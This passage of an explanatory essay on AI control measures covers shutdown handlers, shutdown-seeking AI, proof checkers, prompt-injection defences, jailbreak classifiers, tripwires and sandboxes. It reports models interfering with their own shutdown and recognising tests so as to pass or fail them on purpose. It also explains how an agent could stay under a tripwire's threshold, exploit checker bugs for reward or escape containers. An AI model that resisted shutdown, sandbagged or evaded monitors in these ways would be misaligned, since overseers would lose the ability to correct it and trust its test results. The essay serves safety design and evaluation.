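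This is a fair criticism of using the theorems to predict catastrophe. It helps less with a shutdown handler, because people need the handler most when the agent has misunderstood their preferences or doesn't care about them. Thorstad also reviews experiments in which some leading models interfered with their own shutdown, though clearer instructions greatly reduced the interference.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would prefer doing more work in five steps to doing less in five steps, but would have no preference between a five-step future and a two-step one. It would therefore have no reason to prolong its operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid-based games to behave almost exactly like this.

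Thorstad objects that the loss in performance can be very large. Suppose an agent can finish early with 1 coin or keep going and collect 100. An ordinary agent keeps going. An agent trained to be neutral about length chooses each option half the time and averages 50.5 coins. It still gets the maximum score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, because that measure compares its result only with the best result for the length it chose. Developers might accept this loss to prevent a serious danger, but they would want good evidence that the danger was real.

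### An AI that wants to shut itself down

*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. One advantage is that shutdown is easier to define than most goals people might want to give an AI. Another is that an AI with access to its own off button would press it instead of gathering resources or resisting control.

In March 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* developed this into the design mentioned earlier, which puts a very simple button between two nested sandboxes. The AI's main goal is to shut itself down quickly without disturbing the outside world. If it can't, its second goal is to do useful work for people. A weak AI does useful work because it can't leave the inner sandbox to reach the button, but an AI strong enough to be worrying can get out and presses it.

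The designers have to make the inner sandbox weak against the specific capabilities they want to catch. They could catch an AI that gains unrestricted internet access by setting up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. They could catch one that is able to manipulate people by giving it puzzles about what other people are thinking and rewarding it with the shutdown button for solving them. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating a real person.

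The paper includes an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI if four assumptions held:

1. Any dangerous AI would be more capable, in every relevant respect, than an AI that could already leave the inner sandbox.
2. Developers try an AI somewhere between these two levels first, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button.
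4. Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

For example, suppose a single number could measure capability, an AI could reach the button at level 5, and AIs became dangerous at level 8. If developers planned to test AIs at levels 3, 6 and 9, the one at level 6 would press the button and they would never build the one at level 9. If they went straight from level 4 to level 9, they would get no warning.

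A simple button helps with only part of the third assumption, by making the button likely to work when pressed. That assumption also requires the AI to have learned the intended goal. The paper suggests that an AI previously trained to complete every task might postpone shutdown until it had finished its work, possibly making major changes to the world in the process. The first assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the fourth requires developers to give up a system that may be very profitable. Developers might instead strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown until the AI went back to work.

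The proposal has an advantage over an ordinary stop button. An agent that searches for flaws normally makes its guard less reliable, but here finding a flaw in the inner sandbox leads to shutdown. Designers can also combine the method with other safety measures, although the paper doesn't prove that adding it is always harmless.

One risk the paper describes is that people come to depend on an AI that has worked for years without reaching the button, and then one day it does. Going back to an earlier AI might not help, because a newly published discovery could let that one reach the button too. To make this less likely, it recommends exits that an AI either finds immediately or never finds.

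## Output filters

Unlike a shutdown handler, an output filter doesn't have to track down anything an agent has already started. The hard part is deciding which results to let through. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can make a system tolerate faults only if its safety requirements are well defined, because otherwise nobody can recognise an error. Logicians have an exact definition of a valid proof, and a company can say fairly exactly which payments it permits, but nobody has an exact definition of harmful text.

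### Proof checkers

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in such detail that a computer can check every step. Lean and Coq (now called Rocq) are widely used examples. A proof can come from any source, including an AI system people don't trust, because a small part of the assistant, its kernel, checks the finished proof.

The idea goes back to the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the Automath project in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets what logicians now call the de Bruijn criterion if it writes out every proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. A sceptic then has to trust only that program, and could write their own version of it.

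In Lean, a proof is itself a kind of program. To prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", an AI system supplies a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns its two parts in reverse order. The kernel checks it as follows:

1. The input proves "P and Q", so its first part proves P and its second part proves Q.
2. The function puts the second part before the first, so its output proves "Q and P".
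3. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the function kept the parts in their original order, its output would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it. A long proof may have millions of steps but only a few kinds of step.

Proof checking meets all three conditions that made Sha's sorting example favourable. Validity has an exact definition, checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and rejecting a proof does no harm. This is probably the best case for putting a simple guard around a powerful AI.

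In 2026, AI systems write Lean proofs of both new and old research results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's published proof fills more than 100 pages and relies on decades of earlier work. Someone who has read the statement and trusts the kernel that checked the formal proof doesn't have to read that proof line by line.

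Kernels do contain mistakes. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. One bug, found in 2015, was in a fast evaluator that the kernel used for large calculations. If a type had more than 256 kinds of value, the evaluator could confuse two of them. A user could then prove that two different things were equal and, from that contradiction, prove any statement. The Therac-25's turntable check failed at the same one-byte limit.

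Few mathematicians would find a fault like that by accident. But if developers train an AI system by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, the system earns the same reward for a proof that exploits a bug as for a valid one. The checker is then much like a guard facing an agent that searches for flaws.

The usual precaution is to run the proof through a second checker. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean, can check Lean's main library of mathematics and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. A false proof would have to get past both programs. They could still share a fault, for instance if the logic itself were flawed or the second programmer copied a mistaken idea from the first.

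No checker can verify that the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind. Some mistakes in a statement are harmless. If someone leaves "positive" out of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement becomes false, since 0^*n* + 1^*n* = 1^*n*, and a sound kernel will reject every attempt to prove it. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. If someone types *a* < 0 instead of *a* > 0 for a natural number *a*, no such *a* exists and the statement has a one-line proof. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so *x* − *y* = 0 means only that *x* is no larger than *y*.

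The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is fairly safe from error because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about every efficient algorithm depends on definitions of "algorithm" and "efficient", and an error in either changes what the proof establishes. An author can also slip in an extra assumption, so readers need to check which axioms the proof uses, and Lean can list them. A person can sensibly write the statement and definitions in a file that the AI system can't change. Someone still has to understand that file, but it may be only one page long even if the proof is thousands of pages.

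### Rules on an agent's commands

A rule about an agent's commands can be as short as a theorem, but it usually refers to things outside the computer. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers under this rule: allow a payment if it is no more than £500 and the account is on the approved list, and otherwise hold it for a person to check.

| Requested payment | The rule's decision | What the company wanted |
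|---|---|---|
| £240 to an approved supplier for a genuine invoice | Allow | Allow |
| £240 to an unknown account | Hold | Hold |
| £240 for an invoice that the company has already paid | Allow | Hold |
| £240 to a supplier whose account number someone mistyped in the list | Allow | Hold |
| £240, which the accounting system sends as 24,000 pence | Hold | Allow |

The rule makes two comparisons, so a tester can try all four cases in its logic. It still gets the last three payments wrong. One is wrong because the company forgot to cover duplicate invoices in the specification. For the other two, the rule applied its comparisons correctly to incorrect information.

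The rule also limits each payment but not the total. A cap on the running daily total would fix that, and a monitor could still enforce it, because Schneider showed that monitors can enforce rules about what an agent has done so far.

An agent that reads email has another source of wrong facts, because an email may contain a stranger's instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a system called CaMeL that separates the user's instructions from everything else. If an employee asks the agent to pay the invoice that Anna sent, it works roughly like this:

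1. One language model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program to find Anna's email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the two values. It has no access to tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it send anything.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps and labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
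4. Before the payment, a rule checks the labels. It might require the account number to come from the company's own list and not from an email.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used nearly three times as many tokens, the word fragments that models process. That trade-off seems reasonable where a wrong action would do serious harm. But somebody has to write the rules, and the guarantee covers only what the rules mention. For example, if the second model reads £420 as £240, the labels are still correct and the payment goes through for the wrong amount.

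A monitor sometimes gets its facts from a classifier, a trained model that estimates how likely something is. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent to call an outside service if the call depends on a confidential message. The call in the example depends on two messages, and the classifier gives a 0.45 probability that the first breaks the rule and 0.25 that the second does. The rule needs a yes or a no for each message, so the monitor treats any probability below 0.50 as a no and allows the call.

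Yet the chance that at least one message is confidential may be well over half. It is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.59 if the two are independent, and 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 in the worst case, when they are never both confidential. The monitor built by Solko-Breslin and colleagues would block the call, because it keeps the probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no and calculates an upper limit that holds however the messages are related.

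Using the worst case causes more false blocks. With 20 messages at 0.03 each, the worst case is 0.60, so the monitor would block the call, although the true figure would be 0.46 if the messages were independent.

The method also depends on knowing how often the classifier is wrong. If a classifier makes no mistakes in 1,000 tests, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.3%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't raise this rate, either because the classifier reads only trusted material or because its developers have made it robust. They don't test this assumption, which is a strong one for an agent that reads strangers' email.

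### Why text filters are trained models

The simplest filter for harmful text is a list of forbidden words. In 1996, AOL's filter stopped people from registering accounts in the English town of Scunthorpe because the name contains an obscene word. A list containing "kill" would block questions about the Linux command of that name, which the 20-line stop program uses. Word lists also miss harmful text, because meaning depends on context. "Yes, take them all at once" is harmless as an answer about library books but dangerous as an answer about pills.

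Experts who read the whole conversation can find it hard to judge too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. (Claude Fable 5 is an AI model that the company released in June 2026.)

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign. Testing a company's defences by breaking into its network is high-risk dual use. Whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission, and the conversation may not show either. The same category includes finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, so the right verdict on an answer can change when another company releases a better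 model.

Developers therefore train a model to make these judgements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which had one classifier for requests and another for replies. The developers started with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that, for example, allow the guarded model to help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. They then used the rules to generate large numbers of artificial examples and trained the classifiers on them.

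In automated tests, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they also increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

### The 2026 successor

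In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to attack each design with eight test questions. The table counts a serious failure when an attack got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

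| Design | Computing cost | Serious failures found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

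The last design is the one they recommend for production. It adds about 1% to the cost of running the guarded model.

The probe in this design is remarkably simple in form. As the guarded model processes each token, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

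where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is then averaged over neighbouring tokens, so one odd value doesn't condemn a whole reply. For an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

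Anyone can check this formula in a minute, but they would learn almost nothing about whether the probe works. A probe of that size has nearly 190,000 weights, all learned from examples, and its input comes from inside the model it guards. Such a probe is acceptable when the danger is a person misusing the model, but it would be a weaker defence against a model that was trying to evade the filter.

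The probe works well in tests. When the researchers set the best probe to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, attacks succeeded against it alone about 1.4% of the time on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining their scores helps. In production, it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. But exchanges the probe scores as clearly safe never reach the larger classifier, so it can't catch any harmful ones among them.

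The evidence that the production design is the most robust of the four is weaker than it looks in the table. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The combined results for the three newer designs are stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 failures where about 19 would be expected at the first design's rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the guarded models differed between tests and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards.

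A universal jailbreak was one that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. Nobody found one for the production design. The paid attackers didn't find one for the third design either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The improvement in false refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is relative to the 0.38% it published in 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design. The two intermediate designs refused fewer ordinary requests than the production design.

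### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic used a wider set of classifiers for Fable 5, covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier is triggered, a less capable model answers instead. This is a good safe state because a false alarm only gives the user a somewhat worse answer, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them. At launch, Anthropic said the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. More than 1,000 hours of paid attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

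Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers obtained only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging.

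Anthropic calls this trade-off a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. In biology, the margin at first covered almost the whole subject. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more than the old one.

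For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, while reducing false alarms below their level at Fable 5's launch. The filter's boundary therefore has to move as the guarded model improves, so the filter is never finished in the way a proof kernel can be.

### A theorem about weaker filters

Most text filters use much less computing power than the models they guard, since otherwise they would be too expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this can be a fundamental weakness. Their main theorem is about filters that check prompts. Take any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, there are also a second source of prompts and a language model for which:

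- prompts from the second source make the model produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. The standard version starts with a number and squares it again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. With *n* = 77, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives

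4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16.

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. The remainders of the powers of 2 when divided by 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, *n* has hundreds of digits and there are far more squarings. The proof assumes that nobody without the primes can finish much faster than by doing the squarings in sequence, even with many computers working in parallel. In the proof, the model has enough time to open the puzzle and the filter does not.

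Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat any filter with a practical running time, even one slower than the model. These need weaker cryptographic assumptions, such as the existence of public-key encryption, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

Another theorem covers output filters. For every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a definition of harm under which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it defines harm by hidden content that neither the model nor the filter can detect when the output appears.

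These theorems prove that such models exist, but not that any current model is one. Ball and colleagues admit that their construction may look contrived, but reply that people also considered a weakness in Ethereum contracts theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This precedent is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how likely the problem is for a given model.

The results don't cover several kinds of filter. The main theorem doesn't apply to filters as slow as the model. It requires innocent prompts to be varied, so it doesn't cover an agent that accepts only twelve fixed commands. It also requires the filter to accept nearly all innocent prompts, which Fable 5's first biology filter did not do. None of the theorems covers filters that read the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does.

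Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their argument does not apply to a proof kernel, because an invalid proof is defined as one that fails a check the kernel can run.

"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. This goes further than the paper's theorems, which show that no low-compute filter that reads only text can be guaranteed to work on every possible model. How well a filter works on a particular model still has to be tested.

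### Proof that a filter ran

People who use someone else's agent often can't tell whether the developer runs the advertised filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with attestation, the signed hardware report described earlier. The report contains a digital fingerprint of the filter program and another of the user's message and the agent's reply. Anyone can compare these with the published program and the reply they received. The check detected all 210 alterations the researchers made to the program, the report or the reply.

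Running the agent and filter in protected hardware made them 25% to 38% slower, and producing each report took another tenth of a second. The computer with this hardware rented for $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

The report helps to show that the filter was consulted and that nobody had changed it, but not that the filter judged correctly. In one experiment, the filter was Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, which caught only 54% of unsafe content. Each unsafe message it missed could still come with a valid report. About four in ten of the messages it flagged were safe. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a report as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the filter for weaknesses, because its code has to be public for the check to work.

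In these experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, not in the protected hardware. The report therefore covers only the short program that requested a verdict and acted on it, and users have to trust the outside company to have run the right classifier.

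## Tripwires

A tripwire can be much simpler than a text filter because it only has to detect one telltale event, while a filter has to evaluate everything a system writes. A tripwire consists of a measurement, a threshold, and a response triggered when the measurement reaches the threshold. The figures for the AI model in the last row are invented.

| Tripwire | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
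|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fuel warning in an airliner | Fuel in the tank that feeds an engine | 1,000 kg | Warn the pilots |
| Stock-market circuit breaker | Change in a share index since the previous day's close | 5% | Halt trading for 15 minutes |
| Fake password file | Number of times an AI agent opens it | One | Alert the security team |
| Test of a new AI model | Share of hacking tasks it completes | 50% | Delay the release |

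Computer security has used the word "tripwire" for decades. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) described a program that monitors a computer's files for unauthorised or unexpected changes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the book, developers would test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crossed some boundary. They could test its behaviour, its abilities or the information inside it, and could add bait to expose a badly behaved system.

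### What to measure

A low-fuel warning can make its comparison in one line of code, such as `if fuel < 1000: warn()`. Anyone can check that line, but the warning is only as reliable as the number the line receives, and someone has to decide which number to use. For a program like Kim and Spafford's, administrators have to choose which files should never change, because some files change constantly in normal use. They also have to record the correct versions before an intruder arrives and keep that record where the intruder can't edit it.

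For AI, nobody may know how to directly measure the quantity that matters, such as how much a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that most AI evaluations use tasks much easier than those that would cause a catastrophe. It is reassuring if a model fails the easy tasks, but if it passes, developers still don't know whether it is dangerous. The proposed remedy is a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. This measures something much closer to the danger, but it is difficult and expensive to run.

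A poor choice of measurement can make a working tripwire harmful. In 1997 American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor on board treated any reported roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument screens while they were trying to recover.

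Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. They argue that the choice of what to measure and how to respond can matter far more than whether the monitor is perfect. Their probability of imperfection, PB in the earlier formulas, doesn't cover this choice. How well a measurement tracks the danger can vary with the situation, so assessors have to estimate how often the measurement is right.

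### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions a day and on average one of them is dangerous. A tripwire catches every dangerous action but also fires on 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Each day it gives one true alarm and about 100 false ones. In general, the chance that an alarm is true is

*dt* / (*dt* + (1 − *d*)*f*),

where *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *t* is the share of dangerous actions that set off the alarm, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that do. With *d* = 0.00001, *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.001, the answer is just under 1%.

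Spending five minutes on each alarm would take someone more than eight hours a day. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time. Designers can instead make the tripwire less sensitive, as in this invented example.

| Tripwire | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
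| Medium threshold | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 12.5 |
| High threshold | 30% | 1 in 100,000 | 3.3 |
| Fake password file | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

A fake password file misses most dangerous actions, since most don't involve stealing passwords. But an alert from it deserves serious attention, because harmless work almost never triggers one.

A false alarm is a failure of commission, in which the guard acts when it should not. A missed danger is a failure of omission. For a monitor's missed dangers, Littlewood and Rushby's limit is the one given earlier, M + F × PB. Their limit on the rate of false alarms has a similar form:

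M₂ + G × PB₂.

G is the rate at which a flawed guard would raise false alarms, PB₂ is the probability that the guard has such a flaw, and M₂ covers false alarms that come from shared parts.

A false alarm can happen at any time, whereas a missed danger can happen only when the guarded system does something unsafe. Littlewood and Rushby therefore think that PB = 10^-3 would greatly reduce the risk from missed dangers, but that PB₂ might have to be as low as 10^-6 if false alarms do serious harm. They would accept a PB₂ of about 10^-3 if tests showed that G was low or if a false alarm only sent pilots to a checklist.

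Keeping the guard simple can lower PB₂, but it does not prevent false alarms like the one on Flight 903, where the guard had no flaw in this sense. All 100 false alarms a day in the example could be of that kind.

### The Airbus A340 fuel emergency

People who expect false alarms may also arrange for something else to overrule the tripwire. This may have happened on the Airbus A340, although the reason for the design is uncertain.

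On 7 February 2005 a Virgin Atlantic A340-600 left Hong Kong for London with 311 people on board. Each of its four engines drew fuel from its own inner wing tank. Two control computers were supposed to keep these tanks supplied from others in the centre, tail and outer wings. Each computer rated its own health, and the healthier one took charge. Barnett (2007), in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, the official UK investigation, reconstructs the failure (times are in UTC):

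1. Shortly after take-off at 16:21, a fault message appeared for one control computer. The pilots later tried to reset it, without success.
2. At 19:34 the computer in charge stopped operating the pumps and valves, and its data links to the warning system failed. The other computer didn't take over, probably because its health rating was even lower. From then on, each engine had only the fuel already in its own tank.
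3. At 02:58 the tank for engine 1 fell below 1,000 kg. The computer in charge probably generated a warning but couldn't send it. A separate processor inside that computer should have noticed and shut off its outputs, which would have handed control to the other computer. A programming error had disabled this check.
4. A few minutes later, the fuel fell below the threshold for a backup warning, which came from a separate unit. Airbus had programmed the flight warning computers to disregard this signal unless both control computers had failed. One was still sending data, so no warning appeared.
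5. At 03:28 the tank was empty, and engine 1 lost power over the Netherlands. Engine 4 began to fail about 12 minutes later.

The commander immediately opened valves that let the engines share fuel, and engine 4 recovered within seconds. (Littlewood and Rushby describe both engines as having flamed out.) More than 25 tonnes of fuel remained on board, nearly all of it in the wrong tanks. The pilots began transferring it manually, but their display was missing the arrows that normally show fuel moving, because the arrows also depended on the failed computer. Unsure whether the transfer was working, they diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines, with nobody hurt.

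The backup's threshold was 704 to 840 kg, depending on the fuel's temperature and density. Engine 1 used its last 1,000 kg in about half an hour, so the backup could have given the pilots 21 to 25 minutes' notice. It was a simple and largely independent tripwire, but it gave them no warning because other software discarded its signal. The one condition of the six that failed was that the guard is always consulted.

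Littlewood and Rushby say that nobody has explained why Airbus programmed the warning computers this way. Their "plausible explanation", which is not a finding of the investigation, is that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. A working control computer has more sensor data than the backup and can judge the fuel level more accurately. If this explanation is right, the designers prevented failures of commission in a way that caused a failure of omission.

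There is better evidence that false alarms had affected the people involved. Between November 2004 and the incident, fault messages from the control computers appeared on 39% of the airline's A340-600 flights, mostly because the clocks of two processors inside each computer drifted apart. The airline had told pilots that they didn't need to log a single fault if one reset cleared it, and maintenance crews largely ignored the messages. On this flight the reset failed, but Barnett reports that flying with one control computer didn't concern the pilots any further. Barnett doesn't think the clock problem could have caused the emergency by itself.

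Barnett recommended that the backup trigger a warning whatever the state of the other computers. Airbus added wiring and changed the software, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2006-0287* (2006) covered changes to the fuel control system and the flight warning computer. At the time, European and US rules required low-fuel warnings on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not specifically on large airliners. The US regulator had proposed such a rule in 1987 but withdrew the proposal in 2002.

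Littlewood and Rushby would instead have measured how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. By 19:41 the fuel in engine 1's tank had fallen to the level at which the centre tank should have refilled it, but the centre tank still held more than five tonnes. A tripwire for that mismatch could have fired seven hours before any low-fuel warning. It would need a more complicated measurement, but they think it would be unlikely to cause false alarms.

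### China's stock-market circuit breaker

People, unlike the fuel in a tank, can respond to where a threshold is set. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. All trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

The index fell 5% on the first day. Trading stopped at about 13:13, and prices plunged again when it resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). The 7% rule then closed the market. Three days later, the first halt came at 9:42, 12 minutes after the market opened, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016). Trading resumed at 9:57 and ended for the day at around 10:00. China suspended the mechanism that evening, Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker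 After Stock Rout* (2016) reported.

A common explanation is the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 4.5% and an investor needs to sell shares that day. If trading stops, the investor may be unable to sell, so it makes sense to sell at once. When many investors do this, their selling pushes the index to the threshold. After the first halt, the next threshold is only two percentage points away and would close the market until the following day, so the incentive to sell is even stronger.

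Several findings support this account. Wang, Kim and colleagues concluded that the breakers failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and added to volatility. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes related evidence from China's limits on how far a single share can move in a day. As a share rose towards its upper limit, heavy buying by large investors sped up the rise. That shows a known limit can affect trading, though in this case prices were rising rather than falling and the limits applied to single shares.

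But investors had another reason to sell that week. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) points out that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was due to expire on Friday 8 January. Some analysts expected them to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares, so other investors had good reason to sell first, with or without a circuit breaker. Another statistical analysis found no evidence that the market was more likely to reach the second threshold once it had reached the first. In March 2020, US exchanges halted trading four times after falls of 7%, but the market didn't reach the second threshold of 13% on any of those days.

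The magnet effect probably made the falls faster, especially in the few minutes after trading resumed on 7 January. It is hard to say how much faster, because the breaker was in force for only four days and every halt came in the same troubled week.

An AI agent that knew a threshold would be more likely to stay below it. If an alarm sounded when an agent copied 100 files in an hour, the agent could copy 99 an hour and take 10,000 files in just over four days. A limit on the running total would catch this, as with the payment rule described earlier.

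### Models that recognise tests

Bostrom's version of a tripwire requires the AI not to know about the test, which has become harder to arrange. In late 2026 a leading developer reported in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that its model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it isn't evidence of bad intentions, since a well-behaved model can recognise a test too.

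Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Their test exposes a dangerous model 95% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, and never if it does. A harmless model always passes.

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5.5% |
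| 90% | 90.5% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the developers learn nothing from the test. The line of code that compares the score with the threshold is the same in every row.

More tests help if the model recognises some and not others. If a dangerous model has an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, and fails those it doesn't recognise, it would pass ten in a row only about 0.1% of the time. But if all ten share a clue, such as invented company names or an unusually tidy file system, a model that notices the clue can pass them all, and the developers would learn little more from ten tests than from one.

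Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises such a test can fail it on purpose. A limit eval measures a more relevant ability, but it doesn't stop a model from hiding that ability. The shutdown-seeking AI described earlier would be an exception if its training worked as intended, because it would try to set off the tripwire.

Developers can avoid artificial tests by placing tripwires in an agent's real work. Suppose one in ten of the password files on a company's computers is fake and the agent can't tell which. If it opened 20 at random, it would have an 88% chance of opening at least one fake (1 − 0.9^20). An agent that knew about the fakes but couldn't identify them would have a reason to leave all the files alone. The tripwires stop working if the agent can spot the fakes, for instance because nobody updates them. The company therefore has to keep the fakes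 looking real, and a more capable agent may notice smaller differences.

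## Sandboxes

A sandbox limits how far the effects of an agent's actions can spread, whereas a tripwire alerts people to what the agent has done. Engineers can build a sandbox in several ways, which differ mainly in how much other software has to work correctly for the sandbox to contain those effects.

### Four ways to confine a program

The most basic unit is a process, a running program to which the operating system gives its own area of memory. To open a file or use the network, the process must send a request to the operating system's kernel, which can deny it. But a process normally has all the rights of the person who started it, so an agent that an employee runs can usually read whatever that employee can.

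A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the computer. They see their own files, list of running programs and network settings. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape from any of them.

A virtual machine, like those on the VAX security kernel or Amazon's servers, is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the simulated disks and network cards to escape.

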